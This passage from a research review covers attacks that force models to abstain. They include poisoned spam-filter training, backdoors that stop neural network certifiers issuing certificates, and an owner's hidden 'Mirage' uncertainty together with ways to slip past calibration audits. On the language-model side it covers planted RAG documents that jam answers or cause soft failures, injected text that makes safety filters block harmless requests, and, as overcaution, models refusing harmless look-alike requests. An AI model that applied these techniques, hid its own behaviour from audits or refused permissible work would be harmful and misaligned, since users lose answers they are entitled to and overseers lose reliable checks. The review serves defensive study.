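| PRO with GEN | 81.8% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| PRO with fDBD | 82.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| ROSS with GEN | 78.8% | 72.0% | 56.9% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0% | 74.3% | 59.1% |

Smoothing clearly helps compared with the unprotected scores, but it improves little on PRO against forced false alarms. ROSS is about three points better at 8/255 and slightly worse at 2/255. The gains of up to 40 points that Stoica and colleagues highlight come from missed detections, where PRO does badly because its perturbation doesn't counter an attack that raises the score. On CIFAR-100, ROSS does much better than PRO against forced false alarms (43.8% against 15.2% for the better version of PRO at 8/255), but both are worse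 than guessing.

The stability bonus can't prevent a forced false alarm at the usual threshold, S₉₅. It applies only to images whose median score is above S₉₅, so an image that an attacker has pushed below S₉₅ gets no bonus. A detector with its threshold at S₉₅ therefore makes the same decisions as one that uses the median alone. Any protection at that threshold comes from taking the median of many noisy copies.

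This also suggests that Stoica and colleagues use "false positive" to mean an ordinary image flagged as novel. Their false positive rate is probably the share of ordinary images flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. If it were the share of novel images accepted when 95% of ordinary ones pass, the bonus would barely change it, but adding the bonus to the median of GEN lowered the rate from 53.8% to 45.8%. If the first reading is right, ROSS with fDBD would flag 84.4% of ordinary images under attack at 8/255, and fDBD alone would flag 97.3%.

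These attacks follow the gradient of the underlying score. An attacker who averaged the gradient over many noisy copies, to match what ROSS computes, might do more damage. Even without that change, ROSS averages 59.1%, well below HALO's 77.8% at the same budget. Stoica and colleagues accept that defending against strong attacks may still require adversarial training, such as ALOE or ATOM, but ATOM would be a bad choice against forced false alarms.

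### Other recent detectors

Li, Chang and Chen (2025) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that existing detectors raise many false alarms because they treat altered ordinary images as novel. Their method, SaGD, is meant to prevent these. It combines adversarial training with an optimiser that searches for network weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. The detector then measures how far an image's features lie from those of its neighbours in the training set.

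The results look much better than HALO's. On CIFAR-10, SaGD had an average AUROC of 95.8% without an attack and 94.7% under PGD at 8/255. But Li and colleagues do not report results for altered ordinary images separately from those for altered novel ones, and their five attacks are standard ones for changing a classifier's label. On CIFAR-100, SaGD did slightly better under PGD (88.1%) than without an attack (87.3%). An effective attack on the detector would not improve its performance, so these figures are probably weak evidence of how well SaGD resists forced false alarms.

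*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) presents AROS, which draws on the theory of stable dynamical systems, where a state returns to the same resting point after a small push. AROS trains the network so that the features of ordinary inputs settle at one set of resting points and those of novel inputs at another, and it adds a final layer that keeps the two sets apart. It generates artificial outliers among the features, so it does not need a separate collection of outlier images. A slightly altered image should settle where the original would have, which helps prevent both false alarms and missed novel inputs. A change large enough to move an ordinary image's features to the novel side would still cause a false alarm.

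Models trained on images and text together can also supply outliers for training. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give RODEO (2024) as an example. In their own ablation, outliers helped most against forced false alarms, so better outliers might also improve detectors like HALO. The gain would still depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

### Guarantees that cover only novel inputs

Some OOD detectors have a mathematical proof of robustness. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduces GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), which uses interval bound propagation. This technique starts with the range of values that each pixel could take within the budget, then calculates lower and upper bounds for each unit in the network, layer by layer. For example, if a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − 3b must lie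 between −0.1 and 0.9. The bounds at the last layer give an upper bound on the network's confidence for every altered version of the image within the budget.

GOOD trains the network to make this bound low on outliers. If the bound for a novel image is below the rejection threshold, no attacker with that budget can get the image accepted. GOOD achieved such guarantees on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents ProoD, which gets a similar upper bound by combining an ordinary classifier with a separate certified network that distinguishes familiar from novel inputs.

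An upper bound on confidence rules out missed detections, but it can't rule out forced false alarms, which an attacker causes by lowering the confidence. A network that gave every image a uniform output would satisfy the guarantee and reject everything. To rule out forced false alarms, the designer would need a lower bound, above the threshold, on the confidence around each ordinary image.

Interval bound propagation also produces lower bounds, so the designer could compute such a guarantee with the same technique. A useful guarantee is harder to get, because the network would have to stay confident on every altered version of an ordinary image. Certified classifiers already have to do nearly the same thing, and the GOOD paper presents its small loss of accuracy as an advantage over them. PriorNet's protection was entirely one-sided after training on the uncertainty attack, with certificates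 covering every novel image and no familiar one.

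## Training-time attacks that teach a model to abstain on cue

The attacks so far alter the inputs to a finished model, while those below tamper with its training.

### Poisoned mail and the "unsure" label

SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, gives every email a score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels an email legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. An unsure label is an abstention that leaves the decision to the user. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) point out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that a filter that is unsure about every email saves its users no time.

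Organisations regularly retrain spam filters on the mail they receive, so an attacker can add training data by sending them email. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the victim correctly labels every attack email as spam, so the attack does not depend on mislabelled training data.

SpamBayes learns a score for each word w:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

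N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. A score near 1 is evidence of spam. After a small correction for rare words, the filter combines up to 150 of the scores furthest from 0.5 in an email, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. If an email contains strong evidence both for and against spam, its combined score is close to 0.5 and the filter labels it unsure.

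In the dictionary attack, each attack email contains a whole dictionary. Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and a word that appears in 100 of the legitimate emails and 5 of the spam emails has a spam score of 0.05. After 101 attack emails, its score is 0.51, so the filter ignores a word that used to be evidence that an email was legitimate. A rarer word, found in 20 legitimate emails and 1 spam email, goes from 0.05 to 0.83 and becomes evidence of spam. An ordinary email contains both sorts of word, so its classification moves towards unsure or all the way to spam.

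Nelson and colleagues tested this on a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack emails contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of newsgroup posts. Using words from an English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The attack is easy to spot by size, though, since attack emails making up 2% of the messages contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

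A focused attack needs fewer words. A contractor who wants a rival's bid to be missed could send spam containing the rival's name, products and employees. In one test, the attacker added 300 such emails to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the words in the target email. This changed the label of 60% of the targets, but there were only 20 targets.

Two defences had mixed results. One trains a small filter with and without each new email and leaves out the email if it causes many additional errors on a validation set. It caught every dictionary attack email and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam emails. It could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because they do damage only when the target email arrives, and the validation set may contain nothing like it.

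The other defence resets the two thresholds using held-out mail. Under the dictionary attack, the filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up just 1% of the inbox, so the user still had to sort most of the mail by hand.

### Abstaining when there is no certificate

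Other systems abstain when a certifier can't prove that a prediction is stable within the budget ε. Exact proofs are practical only for small networks, so most certifiers use bounds. Linear certifiers such as CROWN and DeepPoly refine the interval bound propagation described above. They bound each unit's output between two linear functions of the layer's inputs.

At the last layer, each class i has a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ on its logit, and both hold for every altered version of the input within the budget. If the model's label is c, the certifier issues a certificate when

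uᵢ < l_c for every other class i

Suppose the model labels an image a stop sign, and the logit for that class always lies between 4 and 7. If every other logit stays below 3, the certificate holds. If the logit for "yield" could be anywhere between 2 and 5, the ranges overlap and there is no certificate. The prediction may still be safe, because the two logits might rise and fall together so that "stop" stays higher, but bounds calculated separately for each logit can't show this.

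A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. For example, a model that labelled every image a stop sign would qualify for a certificate on every image.

Developers use certifiers offline, to report the share of a test set that gets certificates, or online, where the system runs the certifier on every input and abstains if there is no certificate. An online certificate guarantees that if someone altered the image within the budget, the original would have received the same label. An offline figure doesn't guarantee this for any particular input, and it is a poor guide if later inputs differ from the test set.

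Systems that certify online can abstain often even without an attack. In tests on German traffic signs at ε = 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps, an ordinarily trained network got certificates for only 18.7% of images. Provable training, which fits the network to the certifier's own bounds, raised this to 73.4%, so even that system would abstain on more than a quarter of unaltered signs.

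### Two ways to plant the backdoor

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* how an attacker can make a model abstain much more often on demand. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a model during training and later activates with a trigger. Their trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner of the image. On a road sign, it could be a sticker. This backdoor makes the certifier fail, whereas most backdoors make a model give a particular wrong label.

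In the direct attack, the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim, as a parts manufacturer might supply a car maker. The training minimises

α · L_nat + β · L_rob + γ · L_backdoor

L_nat is the usual loss for labelling clean images correctly, and L_rob is the loss from provable training, which keeps certificates common on clean images. Both help the model pass the victim's tests. For a triggered image with correct label y, the new term is

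L_backdoor = max(0, min over i ≠ y of (l_y − uᵢ))

The bracketed term is the gap between the lower bound of the correct class and the upper bound of a rival. If the smallest gap is positive, the correct label has a certificate, and training shrinks that gap. The loss reaches zero once one rival's range overlaps that of the correct class.

The loss is also zero if the model gives a triggered image a certified wrong label. To prevent this, the attacker can add a fourth term that trains the model to label triggered images correctly.

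In the indirect attack, the victim trains the model, and the attacker only adds images to the training set. Each added image contains the trigger and has a label drawn at random from all the classes. Lorenz and colleagues added one such image for every hundred clean ones.

Random labels destroy certificates because the model can't learn to link the trigger to any one label. If every label is equally likely, the expected loss on triggered images is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, so training pushes their logits towards equality. The inlier attack on OOD detectors lowers the same loss. A certificate requires the winning logit's lower bound to exceed every other logit's upper bound, and when the logits are nearly equal, even narrow bounds overlap. Clean images keep their correct labels and make up 99% of the data, so the model still separates their logits widely.

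### What the backdoors did to digits and traffic signs

The table gives the share of triggered MNIST digits that got a certificate. Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate model for each ε. The last row comes from a separate test that used the fourth loss term and covered only three budgets. The other rows come from their main MNIST results.

| Attack | Training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.05 |
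|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary | 96.9% | 88.3% | 58.3% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| None | adversarial | 97.7% | 92.3% | 70.6% | 33.8% | 10.3% |
| None | provable | 98.2% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Indirect, 1% poisoned | ordinary | 53.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Indirect, 1% poisoned | adversarial | 49.9% | 15.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Indirect, 1% poisoned | provable | 49.2% | 33.8% | 45.9% | 84.7% | 93.6% |
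| Direct | by the attacker | 61.5% | 14.6% | 17.0% | 10.5% | 20.5% |
| Direct, triggered digits labelled correctly | by the attacker | 95.7% | – | 7.8% | – | 0.0% |

The last row shows the clearest case of forced abstention. These models labelled 98.6% of triggered digits correctly on average, but the certifier could not certify any of the digits at ε = 0.05, so an online system would have withheld every correct answer. Without the fourth term, 20.5% of digits kept their certificates at the same ε, perhaps because of the loophole.

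The paper's abstract attributes a drop of up to 95 percentage points to adding 1% of poisoned data. The only drop that large is in this row, from 94.8% to 0.0% under the direct attack, in which the attacker controls all of training. The largest drop from poisoning in the main MNIST results is 77 points, for adversarial training at ε = 0.02.

The published version, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023), replaces this claim. Its abstract states that 1% poisoned data can make a model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs with the trigger. In the 2021 results, some poisoned models already got no certificates for triggered digits. But the clean versions of those models got certificates for at most 33.8% of the same digits, so most of the abstentions would have happened without the poisoning.

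The 2021 paper also gives two results for what looks like the same experiment. With ordinary training, ε = 0.02 and 1% poisoning, the certified share is 15.6% in the main results but 3.5% in a test of different amounts of poison. Both are large drops from 88.3%. Lorenz and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two results. The 15.6% figure reappears in their test of defences, and certifying the same model with DeepPoly gave 15.9%.

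The traffic-sign results use a convolutional network, which is harder to certify, and only the indirect attack.

| Training | ε | No attack, no trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 46.7% | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 18.7% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.005 | 62.5% | 56.4% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial | 0.01 | 40.1% | 32.0% | 9.3% |
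| Provable | 0.005 | 83.2% | 82.2% | 40.8% |
| Provable | 0.01 | 73.4% | 73.5% | 32.2% |

For the provably trained model at ε = 0.01, the trigger cuts the share of signs that are certified from about 73% to 32.2%, so an online system would abstain on 68% of signs instead of 27%. Without the trigger, this model appears normal. With the other two kinds of training, poisoning lowers the model's score on clean signs by six to eight points, but a victim would notice the drop only by comparing the model with one trained on clean data.

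The trigger itself is harmless. On models without the backdoor, it changed the certified share of traffic signs by less than one point.

Poisoning also lowers accuracy on triggered images. The provably trained sign models labelled 90.0% of triggered signs correctly without the attack and 29.1% with it, so many of the abstentions withhold a wrong answer. The attack still forces these abstentions, because without the poison the model would have labelled most of these signs correctly. But once the model is poisoned, abstaining is often the better outcome.

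On a larger network, with six convolutional layers, the certifier certified fewer clean images, so the attack had fewer to block. At ε = 0.01, it could not certify any images, even without the trigger. At ε = 0.003, it certified 50% of clean signs and 32% of triggered ones.

### Certificates for wrong labels

In one case, poisoning failed to cause abstentions, but the result was arguably worse for the operator. With provable training on MNIST, the certified share of triggered digits fell to 33.8% at ε = 0.02, then rose to 84.7% at 0.04 and 93.6% at 0.05. These models correctly classified an average of 8.8% of triggered digits, about the same as guessing.

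Averaged over the five budgets, 61.4% of triggered digits had certificates. At most 8.8% had both a certificate and a correct label, so more than half of all triggered digits had a certificate for a wrong label, which an online system would have returned as proven.

Lorenz and colleagues suggest that provable training causes this, because it rewards a wide gap between the chosen class and the others for every perturbation within the budget. When the labels carry no information, the model can get that gap by predicting an arbitrary label whatever the pixels are. The effect is strongest at large budgets, where training rewards stability most strongly, and was much weaker on traffic signs, where the budgets were smaller.

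### Why the usual backdoor defences failed

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences, all designed for backdoors that cause a particular wrong label.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Removing three quarters of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of the poisoned MNIST model (ordinary training, ε = 0.02) raised the share of triggered digits that were certified from 15.6% to 38.0%, and accuracy on triggered digits from 29.3% to 63.6%. The paper's conclusion that fine-pruning has little to no effect is a bit harsh, but the system would still abstain on 62% of triggered digits, compared with 9% of clean ones.

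For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to every clean image. A label that needs an unusually small pattern is probably the target of a backdoor. Here no label stood out, because random labels don't favour any class. The later steps that remove a backdoor need such a pattern, so they could not start.

Trojan network detection constructs inputs that strongly activate the network's neurons and compares the resulting logits with those for ordinary inputs. A large increase suggests a backdoor. This backdoor shifted all the logits by similar amounts, so the method did not detect it either.

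A defender could instead search for a small pattern that removes certificates from many clean images at once, as this backdoor's trigger does, but Lorenz and colleagues did not try this. Measuring each training image's effect on clean test data, as in the spam filter's defence, would probably not help, because the poison does little damage until the trigger appears.

### When the model's owner is the attacker

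A model's owner may also want it to abstain. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid lending to a certain group. Refusing them openly could bring charges of discrimination, but if the model is "uncertain" about them, the lender can send them through a long review that many will abandon. Unlike the certifier backdoors, this scheme needs no trigger.

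Their attack, Mirage, starts from an ordinary model with well-calibrated confidence and fine-tunes it with two losses. Outside the chosen group, the loss is the usual cross-entropy. Inside it, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and a nearly uniform target:

- b + (1 − b)/C for the correct class
- (1 − b)/C for each other class

C is the number of classes, and b sets how far the correct class's probability stays above the others. (The paper writes b as ε, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) If the model predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, b = 0.2 gives the correct outcome a probability of 60% and the other 40%. A lender with a rejection threshold of 70% would then abstain on the whole group, although the model still ranks the correct outcome first.

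Rabanser and colleagues also prove that an owner could do this without fine-tuning. They construct extra neurons that add fixed amounts to the logits for inputs within a chosen range of values and leave the network's output unchanged for all other inputs. Proving that an answer came from a particular network does not rule out the attack, because the false uncertainty can be part of the network.

Mirage leaves a trace in the model's calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence are correct. Under Mirage, the targeted answers have a confidence of 60% but are correct far more often. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures such gaps. To compute it, an auditor sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by each bin's share of the answers.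 The auditor can also check the gap in a single bin.

| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy on the group, before and after | ECE, before and after | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income above $50,000 | married, in a professional specialty job | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
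| Age from a photograph | white men | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes | willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |

Accuracy hardly changes, so an audit of accuracy would miss the attack. The calibration gap grows in every case, but for loans it is smaller than the attack alone would produce. The targeted applicants get about 60% confidence and 94% accuracy, a gap of 0.34, while the gap for their whole confidence bin is 0.114. The bin probably also includes applicants about whom the model is genuinely uncertain, which shrinks the gap. If 60 of 100 predictions in the bin are well calibrated and 40 come from Mirage, accuracy is about 74% and the gap is only 0.14.

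In the willow result, the ECE rose by 0.116, although changing the confidence of 1% of the images can move it by at most 0.02. The fine-tuning must also have changed the model's confidence on many other images, which would make this attack easier to detect than a more targeted one.

### Auditing a model without seeing it

An auditor who asks the owner for confidence values can't be sure that they are genuine, and an owner may refuse to hand over the model. Confidential Guardian addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that hidden data have some property without revealing anything else about them. It works as follows:

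1. The owner commits to a model, which fixes its weights without disclosing them, and proves that its outputs on a set of reference data come from that model.
2. The protocol sorts the answers into confidence bins and adds up the confidence and the number of correct answers in each bin. These totals stay hidden.
3. The owner proves whether the gap in every bin is below a tolerance α, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

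The time and communication needed for the proof depend on the size of the model. For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication per reference applicant on a laptop, or a little over an hour for all 9,000. For the model that estimates age from photographs, it took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per image. At that rate, its 4,741 reference images would take 18 days.

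The reference data must include enough people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed members of that group, the attack became steadily harder to detect. A failed audit is only a reason to investigate, since models trained without the attack can also be badly calibrated.

Choosing the tolerance α is difficult for the same reason. Rabanser and colleagues suggest an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03 as a realistic margin for ordinary imperfections. But their two image models trained without the attack had an ECE of almost 0.07. Because ECE is an average of the gaps across bins, each model must have at least one bin with a gap that large, so both would fail. A tolerance of 0.1 would catch the attack on loan applicants but could miss the one on incomes, where the gap in the targeted bin was 0.092.

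An owner can make detection harder by choosing a larger b, which leaves the group's confidence closer to normal. At b = 0.8, the gap in the targeted bin for loans fell to 0.042. But the attack then becomes less useful, because the targeted applicants' confidence values overlap more with everyone else's and the rejection threshold no longer separates the two groups cleanly.

Setting b to zero may be a better way to evade the audit. The model then has no reason to favour the correct answer, and its accuracy on the targeted loan applicants drops to 51.3%, which would not matter to a lender that plans to reject them anyway. The model's confidence on these applicants is also about 50%, so it looks well calibrated, with a gap of only 0.025 in the targeted bin. Rabanser and colleagues expect an accuracy audit to catch this easily, but overall accuracy falls only from 91.7% to 91.0%. To catch it,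 an auditor would have to check accuracy within each group as well as calibration, and would need to know which groups to check.

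## Forced refusals in language models and their safety filters

A language model can withhold an answer by saying that it doesn't know or by refusing on safety grounds, and a separate filter can block the request. A model that says "I don't know" is abstaining because of uncertainty, like a classifier that abstains when its softmax score is low. A filter that blocks a harmless request is a classifier raising a false alarm, as an OOD detector can, except that it detects danger instead of novelty. The model's own safety refusal of a harmless request is also closer to a false alarm than to an abstention from uncertainty, because the model may well be able to answer correctly. Such refusals happen without an attacker too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

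### Planting a document that blocks an answer

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which lets a model consult a collection of documents before it answers. The system turns the question and every document into lists of numbers (embeddings), finds the few documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that an attacker can stop the system from answering a chosen question by adding a single document to the collection. A business owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. A refusal is less conspicuous than a false answer because it contains no claim to check.

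The attacker in this setting knows neither the model nor the embeddings, but can query the system and edit the planted document. The document begins with the question itself, which gets it retrieved more than 97% of the time. The rest consists of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the attacker finds by trial and error:

1. Choose a target refusal, such as a statement that the documents lack the information or that answering would be unsafe.
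2. Pick one of the 50 positions at random and try 32 other tokens there, asking the system the question each time.
3. Keep the version whose response is closest in meaning to the target refusal, and repeat.

The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries per document. A simpler attack, instruction injection, replaces the 50 tokens with an order to ignore the other documents and give the target refusal.

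A question counts as jammed if the system answers it before the attack but not afterwards. Another language model judged whether each response answered the question, regardless of whether the answer was right. The measure therefore includes some questions that the system answered wrongly before the attack, and losing those answers is not a forced abstention in the sense used so far. The table gives the share of jammed questions on Natural Questions, a Wikipedia-based benchmark, with one of the two embedding models tested.

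| Model | Optimised tokens, "no information" | Optimised tokens, "unsafe" | Instruction, "no information" | Instruction, "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61% | 68% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 60% | 56% | 87% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 73% | 73% | 47% |
| Vicuna-7B | 45% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Vicuna-13B | 50% | 42% | 86% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 45% | 82% | 21% |

The column headings name the type of refusal the attacker aimed for, but any non-answer counted as a success. The figures therefore don't show how many responses were abstentions due to uncertainty and how many were safety refusals.

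The optimised documents rarely worked on other models. On eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, they jammed at most 13% of questions. Documents optimised directly against GPT-4o jammed one question out of ten, and those optimised against GPT-4o mini jammed three out of ten. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Shafran and colleagues also argue that safer models are easier to jam, because the attack exploits their tendency to refuse. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on one trustworthiness benchmark and was the most vulnerable. But that comparison covered only three models, and the rankings on other safety benchmarks did not match the models' vulnerability.

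Several defences worked against the optimised documents. These documents are mostly gibberish, so a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, separates them almost perfectly from ordinary ones. Rewording the question before the search cut the jamming rate to 16% or less. Even without an attack, however, rewording made the systems stop answering between 5% and 14% of questions, depending on the model, and start answering a similar share of others. SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions in outside text, kept the jamming rate at 20% or less for both kinds of attack.

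### Making a harmless question look dangerous

Newer models resist these early attacks better, but they remain vulnerable to fluent documents about invented risks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* that optimised tokens blocked answers to 63.7% of Natural Questions queries on Llama-3-8B but only 21.5% on GPT-5.2. Their own attack, TabooRAG, places the subject of the question in a made-up context where answering would seem harmful or unlawful. For a question about someone's identity, the document might describe a court order protecting that identity, without instructing the model to refuse.

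The attacker uses a language model to write the document, then tests it on a stand-in RAG system. If the document ranks too low in the search or the stand-in system still answers, the model rewrites it using that feedback. Once the document passes both tests, the attacker plants it in the real system without having queried that system. This takes about nine model calls per question, compared with almost 4,000 for the optimised tokens.

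The table gives the share of questions blocked on GPT-5.2. MS-MARCO contains web search questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several documents. The second figure in each cell is the share blocked when Prompt-Guard, which detects injected instructions, screens new documents before they enter the collection.

| Attack | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
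|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised tokens | 21.5%, 5.0% | 19.5%, 4.6% | 25.2%, 6.5% |
| Safety warning with an order to refuse | 25.0%, 0.0% | 8.5%, 1.3% | 87.7%, 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 76.3%, 73.1% | 68.5%, 67.8% | 94.5%, 76.0% |

These percentages exclude questions that GPT-5.2 did not answer even without an attack. The published figures are consistent with the model having answered 108, 153 and 65 questions out of the 200 in each set when it was not under attack. If so, it left about two thirds of the HotpotQA questions unanswered, and the 94.5% is based on only 65 questions.

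TabooRAG documents also transfer well between models. Documents tested only on Llama-3-8B blocked 83.3% of Natural Questions queries on GPT-5.2. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse similar categories of risk. As evidence, they show that the same documents tend to succeed or fail across models, and that results from other model families predicted which questions an attack would block on a given model with an average AUROC of 0.80.

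However, all nine models received the same other passages for each question. Where those passages contained little evidence, a planted document might stop any model from answering, whatever its safety training. The success measure doesn't rule this out, because it counts every response that declines to answer, whether the stated reason is a risk or a lack of information. TabooRAG is designed to cause false alarms, but an unknown share of its successes may be abstentions caused by uncertainty.

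None of the defences tested on GPT-5.2 stopped the attack. Rewording the question lowered the share of questions blocked on MS-MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8%, but hardly changed it on Natural Questions or HotpotQA. A fake-news classifier lowered it to 53.7% on Natural Questions and 76.9% on HotpotQA, with little effect on MS-MARCO. A plausibility check had almost no effect. All these tests used public benchmarks, not production systems, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

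### Responses that avoid answering without refusing

A system can also withhold an answer while appearing to give one. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call this a soft failure. The response discusses the topic fluently but cites invented disagreements between sources and never commits to an answer. Their attack, DEJA, plants one document per question and rewrites it for up to ten rounds. In each round, a language model scores how useful the system's response is, and the attack keeps the documents that bring the score closest to 3. A normal answer scores at least 4, a soft failure between 2 and 3.5, and an open refusal below 2.

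On two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, DEJA turned between 80% and 98% of useful answers into soft failures, depending on the model and the questions. Open refusals made up less than 15% of responses in every case. A standard refusal detector flagged almost none of the responses, and on Natural Questions a perplexity filter identified planted documents little better than chance. Rewording those questions lowered DEJA's success rate only from 96.7% to 91.3%.

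GPT-4.1 mini scored the responses both during the search and in the final test, which may favour the attack, though Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also checked the scores with human raters and other models. Most of their evidence comes from old, small models, with only limited tests on newer proprietary ones. If the attack works on current systems, it could be worse than an open refusal in one respect, because nothing triggers the system's fallback.

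### Making a safety filter block harmless requests

Planted documents affect anyone who asks the targeted question, but *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) considers an attacker who wants to block almost everything a particular user asks. Many applications insert the user's request into a prompt template stored in a configuration file. The attacker could exploit a software flaw to add text to the template, or publish a tampered template for users to copy. In a system of several AI agents, a compromised agent could pass on the text instead. The experiments assume one of these routes has succeeded and measure only how the filter reacts.

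An attacker who has the filter's weights starts with an openly harmful prompt, which the filter already blocks. The attacker then uses gradients to replace tokens and uses attention values to find and delete unimportant ones. At each step, the attacker keeps a version that is shorter and less similar to the original prompt but still makes the filter block harmless requests. The result is usually a nearly meaningless string of 20 to 80 characters.

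The table shows the share of harmless requests that were blocked. Llama Guard is a series of separate filters from Meta, while Vicuna is a chat model that refuses requests itself. In the last column, the attacker could use only English words that were not on a list of toxic words.

| Target | Text at the end | Text at a random place | Random place, restricted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
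| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.9% | 94.3% | 88.5% |

Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to force into a false alarm than the last, most clearly when the attack inserted its text at a random place in the prompt. Restricting which words the attack could use made little difference against Llama Guard 3, so the attack does not depend on obviously toxic vocabulary. It worked best on short requests, where the inserted text makes up more of the prompt.

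An attacker without access to the weights can try random changes to the words. Text found this way and placed at the end of the prompt blocked 85.1% of requests on Llama Guard 3, 52.7% on GPT-3.5 and 15.5% on GPT-4o. Text optimised for Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% on GPT-4o. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is not a reasoning model in the usual sense, so the cause is probably something else. Fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples, a training-time attack like those above, also worked much better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4o.

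Two existing defences reduced the number of blocks forced by the white-box attack. One makes random changes to the prompt, and the other adds text optimised to counteract an attack. But both made the filter too inaccurate to use. Even without an attack, it caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Inspecting the template and removing the inserted text would take far fewer resources.

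An attacker who can edit a template could also break the application outright, but forced refusals are harder to notice because users are accustomed to filters that sometimes block harmless requests. The targets here date from 2024 or earlier, so the block rates are weak evidence about current filters. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that newer filters for AI agents have a different weakness, where planted text delays the verdict by making the filter reason at great length.

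### Lowering the confidence that a model states

Some operators ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage, which they can compare with a rejection threshold. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the stated confidence with changes that keep the question's meaning. One attack removes each word in turn to see which ones affect the confidence most, then replaces those with synonyms. Another tries random substitutions, swaps and deletions to find ones that lower the confidence.

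The table shows the second attack on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multi-step version, the model gives its confidence in each step of its reasoning and then in the answer.

| Model | Prompt | Average confidence, before and after | Questions with lower confidence | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | direct | 87.1%, 83.1% | 19.0% | 57.1% |
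| Llama-3-8B | multi-step | 61.0%, 49.8% | 52.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | direct | 94.1%, 93.4% | 9.0% | 21.6% |
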